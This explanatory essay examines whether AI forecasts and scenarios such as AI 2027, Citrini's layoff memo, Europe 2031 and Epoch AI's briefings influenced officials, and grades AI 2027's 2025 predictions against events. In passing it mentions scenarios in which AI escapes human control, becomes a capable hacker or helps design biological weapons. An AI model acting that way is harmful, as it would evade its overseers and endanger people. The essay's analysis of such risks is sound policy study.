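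A Platformer columnist argues that a new frontier model later made officials in the administration reconsider AI safety. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so he has a conflict of interest. If he is right, seeing what a model could do changed more minds in the White House than reading about it had.

### The market fall of 23 February

American share prices fell on Monday 23 February 2026, the day after Citrini published its memo, but too much else had happened to calculate how much the memo contributed. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reported that the S&P 500 lost 1%. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and Trump had announced a new 10% tariff, which he raised to 15% on Saturday. Choe put these tariffs first and fears about AI second, and did not mention Citrini.

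Other commentators linked the selling to Citrini's report. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, wrote around midday that the "proximate cause is said to be" the report. He also noted that the S&P 500 had opened almost level and briefly risen, although the memo had been out since Sunday. Investors may have needed a few hours to read the 7,000-word memo, or they may have sold because others were selling.

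Individual shares are better evidence than the index. In the table, the figures for DoorDash, American Express, the software fund and IBM come from The Edge Singapore, and the others come from Choe.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Explanation in the news reports |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash and American Express | More than 6.5% each | Citrini's memo |
| A fund of software companies | 4.8% | Citrini's memo and wider fears about AI |
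| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's announcement that Claude Code can help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Snow and high winds |
| Novo Nordisk (US-traded) | 16.4% | A disappointing trial of a weight-loss drug |

The memo is most likely to have affected the shares of DoorDash and American Express. Both fell at least 5.5 percentage points more than the index, and neither of Anthropic's announcements was about delivery or payments. But the falls may have had other causes, since snow could have disrupted deliveries and investors had for weeks been selling companies that looked vulnerable to AI.

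A researcher could test the memo's effect by matching each company it names with a similar company it doesn't, then comparing their share prices hour by hour. If only the named companies' shares fell sharply, the memo would probably be the cause.

### The White House's reply to Citrini

Bloomberg asked Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, about the memo. He said it "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*, and called it "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report*.

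Yared said AI could either raise production, income and spending together or fail to deliver on its promise. His argument, like Armstrong's objection in the Financial Times, relies on the accounting rule that whatever an economy sells is income for somebody. Citrini's defenders could reply that the income might go to the owners of AI companies, who would spend a smaller share of it than the laid-off workers had, and that this could reduce demand. But if companies couldn't sell what they made, they would produce less, and the boom in output would end too. Workers could therefore still lose income, but the accounting rule makes Citrini's combination of events harder to sustain.

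Yared clearly knew the memo's main argument, but he could have learned it from journalists' summaries of the plot without reading the memo. He commented on it because a reporter asked him to. The fall in share prices probably did more than the memo's millions of views on X to bring it to the White House's attention. A scenario about biological weapons, for example, would not have got attention that way.

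### *Europe 2031* among European officials

Officials may have come closer to using *Europe 2031*. According to a Guardian report that Pearl cites, members of the European Parliament had read it within days, and it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. Pearl doesn't say which members read the story or what the diplomats took from it, so the diplomats could have adopted one of its proposals or merely mentioned it.

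Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that the scenario was also widely discussed in Brussels technology circles. Juijn, one of its authors, told him that it "plays into an existing sentiment" about Brussels, and that for many people the team had said "the quiet part out loud". Officials who already wanted Europe to move faster may therefore have used the scenario to support their position. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe thought it unfair to portray EU policymakers as out of touch, and said that Commission staff understand the technology well.

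### Briefings, paid advice and commissions

Epoch AI's contacts with governments are less public but more direct. In 2025 it gave unpaid briefings to members of Congress, at an Aspen Institute conference, and to congressional staff. It also gave an unpaid briefing to the British government's AI directorate, and its staff took part in the British technology department's first AI Energy Council.

At least three public bodies used Epoch AI's paid services. The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office consulted it, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder, commissioned short data analyses. Epoch AI counts 13 commissioned projects and consultations for the year, but some were for private clients, including Google DeepMind and the investment firm Bridgewater.

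Paying for advice is stronger evidence of interest than attending a briefing. An agency that hires a consultant usually has a question and a budget, while a member of Congress might go to a conference to meet people or see the location. Epoch AI does not say what the agencies asked or what they did afterwards. Much of its work describes current computing power and AI performance, so some of this advice may not have involved forecasts.

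The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley Park summit. The commission shows that officials wanted an authoritative summary of the evidence, and the advisers whom governments nominated were presumably among the report's first readers. But it doesn't show that the officials themselves read the report. By the time a report appears, the official who commissioned it may have moved to another job, and the minister who receives it may have different priorities.

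Commissioning also gives sober works an advantage unrelated to their format. A department that has paid for a report has a reason to circulate it, whereas the *AI 2027* team had to persuade officials to look at a website that nobody in government had requested.

### What members of Congress have said

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used AI to research what every member of Congress has said publicly about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web and collected quotations. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work, and how concerned they were about existential risk and competition with China. The analysis, which cost a few hundred dollars in total, also compared these scores with an existing measure of each member's ideology.

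Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 of the 535 members of Congress. The author judged that roughly 20 members, about 4%, took AGI seriously. The list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders.

These 21 members disagree about what the danger is. Seven, including six of the ten Republicans, worry mainly about losing a race with China and say little or nothing about AI escaping human control. Most of the others also discuss safety. *AI 2027* covers both concerns, so members with either one could have read it, as could members who found it unconvincing.

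The results have several weaknesses even as a guide to members' views. The author averaged GPT-4o's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a 60% chance of 90 and a 40% chance of 30 would give 66. This reduces random variation but wouldn't correct any consistent errors in how the model scored sarcasm or campaign language. The author checked many quotations, found at least one minor mistake and spot-checked some scores, but did not run a systematic second pass.

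Claude may also have missed relevant statements, particularly on X. One reader who works in policy warned that politicians can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. A member who hasn't been quoted publicly might still have read a great deal.

The analysis is even weaker as evidence of what members read, because the author did not record which works they mentioned. Three of the members most concerned about safety have a technical background that could explain their interest without a viral story. Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's degree in machine learning.

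The author published all the quotations Claude extracted, so anyone can search them for mentions of *AI 2027*, Epoch AI or the Safety Report. Few politicians name their sources, but even a handful of mentions would be better evidence than a score out of 100. Finding the date of each member's first statement about AGI would also show how many were discussing it before April 2025.

### Why officials may not use forecasts

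Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND report that decisionmakers have historically underused forecasts, in part because a forecast seldom shows how a decision would change the outcome. In their example, an event has a 20% chance of happening. An official who learns this still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise that chance, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a cyberattack would cost $100 billion and new defences would cost $2 billion. If the defences cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 10%, they save $10 billion on average, five times their cost. If they cut it only to 19%, they save $1 billion on average, half their cost. The 20% forecast is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide whether to buy the defences.

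Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. They would combine the answers with scenario planning, which defence planners use to prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments would also choose triggers for revisiting their plans, such as an AI system that can complete weeks-long software projects by itself, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues expect that senior officials would have to direct this work, because it rarely happens on its own.

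The Brazilian experiment supports this argument. Researchers told mayors what would happen if they sent taxpayers reminder letters, and many mayors adopted the policy. Epoch AI's government clients are a partial exception, since they paid for its advice even though a trend in computing power is not a conditional forecast. But officials can ask about their own decisions in a consultation, which they can't do with a published chart.

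*AI 2027* shows a choice changing the outcome, because its two endings depend on whether the company slows down. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests this may not be enough, because he understood the choice but didn't know whether China would also pause. A story in which a slowdown works doesn't show how likely one is to work in reality. Officials commented on Citrini's memo because it was in the news. Their reaction had little to do with conditional forecasts, and it doesn't show that they used the memo.

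*Europe 2031* illustrates a risk in RAND's proposal. The scenario recommends deregulating data centre construction and working with companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to build in Europe. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that the public investment this involves would give Europe "a false sense of security". Juijn replied that few European firms can build at that scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to centres on its own soil. The story makes the cost of inaction vivid but gives readers little help in deciding whether Meyers or Juijn is right.

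Pearl objects more generally that writers of speculative fiction begin with an apocalyptic ending and include only the steps that lead to it. Attaching a scenario to a forecast could therefore make a weak causal claim look as well supported as the forecast's numbers. Planners could reduce this risk by asking forecasters who did not write the scenario to estimate each policy's effect.

Officials might also ignore AI forecasts simply because the forecasts disagree and keep changing. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Conditional questions wouldn't remove that disagreement and could add to it, since experts would also have to predict how governments and companies would respond. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials use a forecast more when it comes with a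 conditional scenario.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, estimated that progress in 2025 on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
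| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over its closest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team reached the 65% figure by averaging across categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging all 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, partly because seven of them concerned computing power, where growth had mostly kept pace. The team preferred the lower figure because they considered the other categories more important.

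They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Coding agents had become valuable to professionals, while agents that book travel or order food had struggled to attract users, as in the story. But the authors graded their own work, and some of these predictions were easy or vague. One reader pointed out that the authors had never defined how often "frequently updated" models would change.

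At 65% of the story's pace, the rapid automation of AI research that it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Events since then have led the team to move its forecasts earlier. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of what the story predicted.

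The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) gave a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

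An official who read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and never followed the revisions would have a date close to the authors' current forecast, while one who followed them until the February 2026 grading would have a later date. Neither date is necessarily right, since 2027 hasn't happened yet, but the changes show that plans should put little weight on any single date from this source.

### What a reader of only one kind would have missed

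Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. An official who reads the survey today gets opinions from the autumn of 2023, and events up to December 2026 can't prove or disprove a median of 2047. The survey's 10% chance of such machines by 2027 deserved more attention than it got, because even that chance of such a large change within four years is a good reason to prepare.

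Readers of the survey alone would also have learned little about the sequence of events. The survey gives dates for milestones, but *AI 2027* explains why coding might advance first, how companies might use AI to speed up their own research, and why governments might hesitate to slow them down. The AI systems in the scenario are also becoming capable hackers and could help terrorists design biological weapons. By the February grading, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels for biological weapons.

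However, someone who read only *AI 2027* could easily have missed the range of expert opinion and the gap of almost seventy years between the survey's forecasts for its two definitions of full automation. Readers of Citrini's memo could have missed them too. The memo combines rapid AI progress with rapid layoffs, and an official who knew that researchers expect a long delay between the two would have had a reason to question it before Yared did.

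Like *AI 2027*, more conventional short-term forecasts were too optimistic about a coding benchmark and too cautious about revenue. In a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best result was 81%. They also predicted about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. The survey was meant partly to track the world view behind *AI 2027*, so its respondents may have been unusually sympathetic to that view.

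Forecasts for 2026 have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviewed predictions made in January and found that, by early March, the prediction for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative. As AI produced new proofs over the summer, the prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, although this turned out to be more ambiguous.

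The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is harder to grade because it offers five very different futures without probabilities. Progress in 2026 has made the slowdown scenario look less likely for now. Little would have surprised an official who read only this report, but it would not have helped them decide which future to prepare for first. Triggers like those in RAND's proposal would make such a report more useful, because officials could agree in advance which events should shift their attention from one future to another.

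In *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026, the United States blocks European access to the best AI models in 2029. Two days after publication, the US government demanded that Anthropic stop foreigners and anyone outside the country from using its latest Fable model. Lawfare later reported that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so the disruption was much less severe than the permanent dependence in the story. A European official who had read the scenario that week would have recognised the problem, but would have expected three more years to prepare for it.
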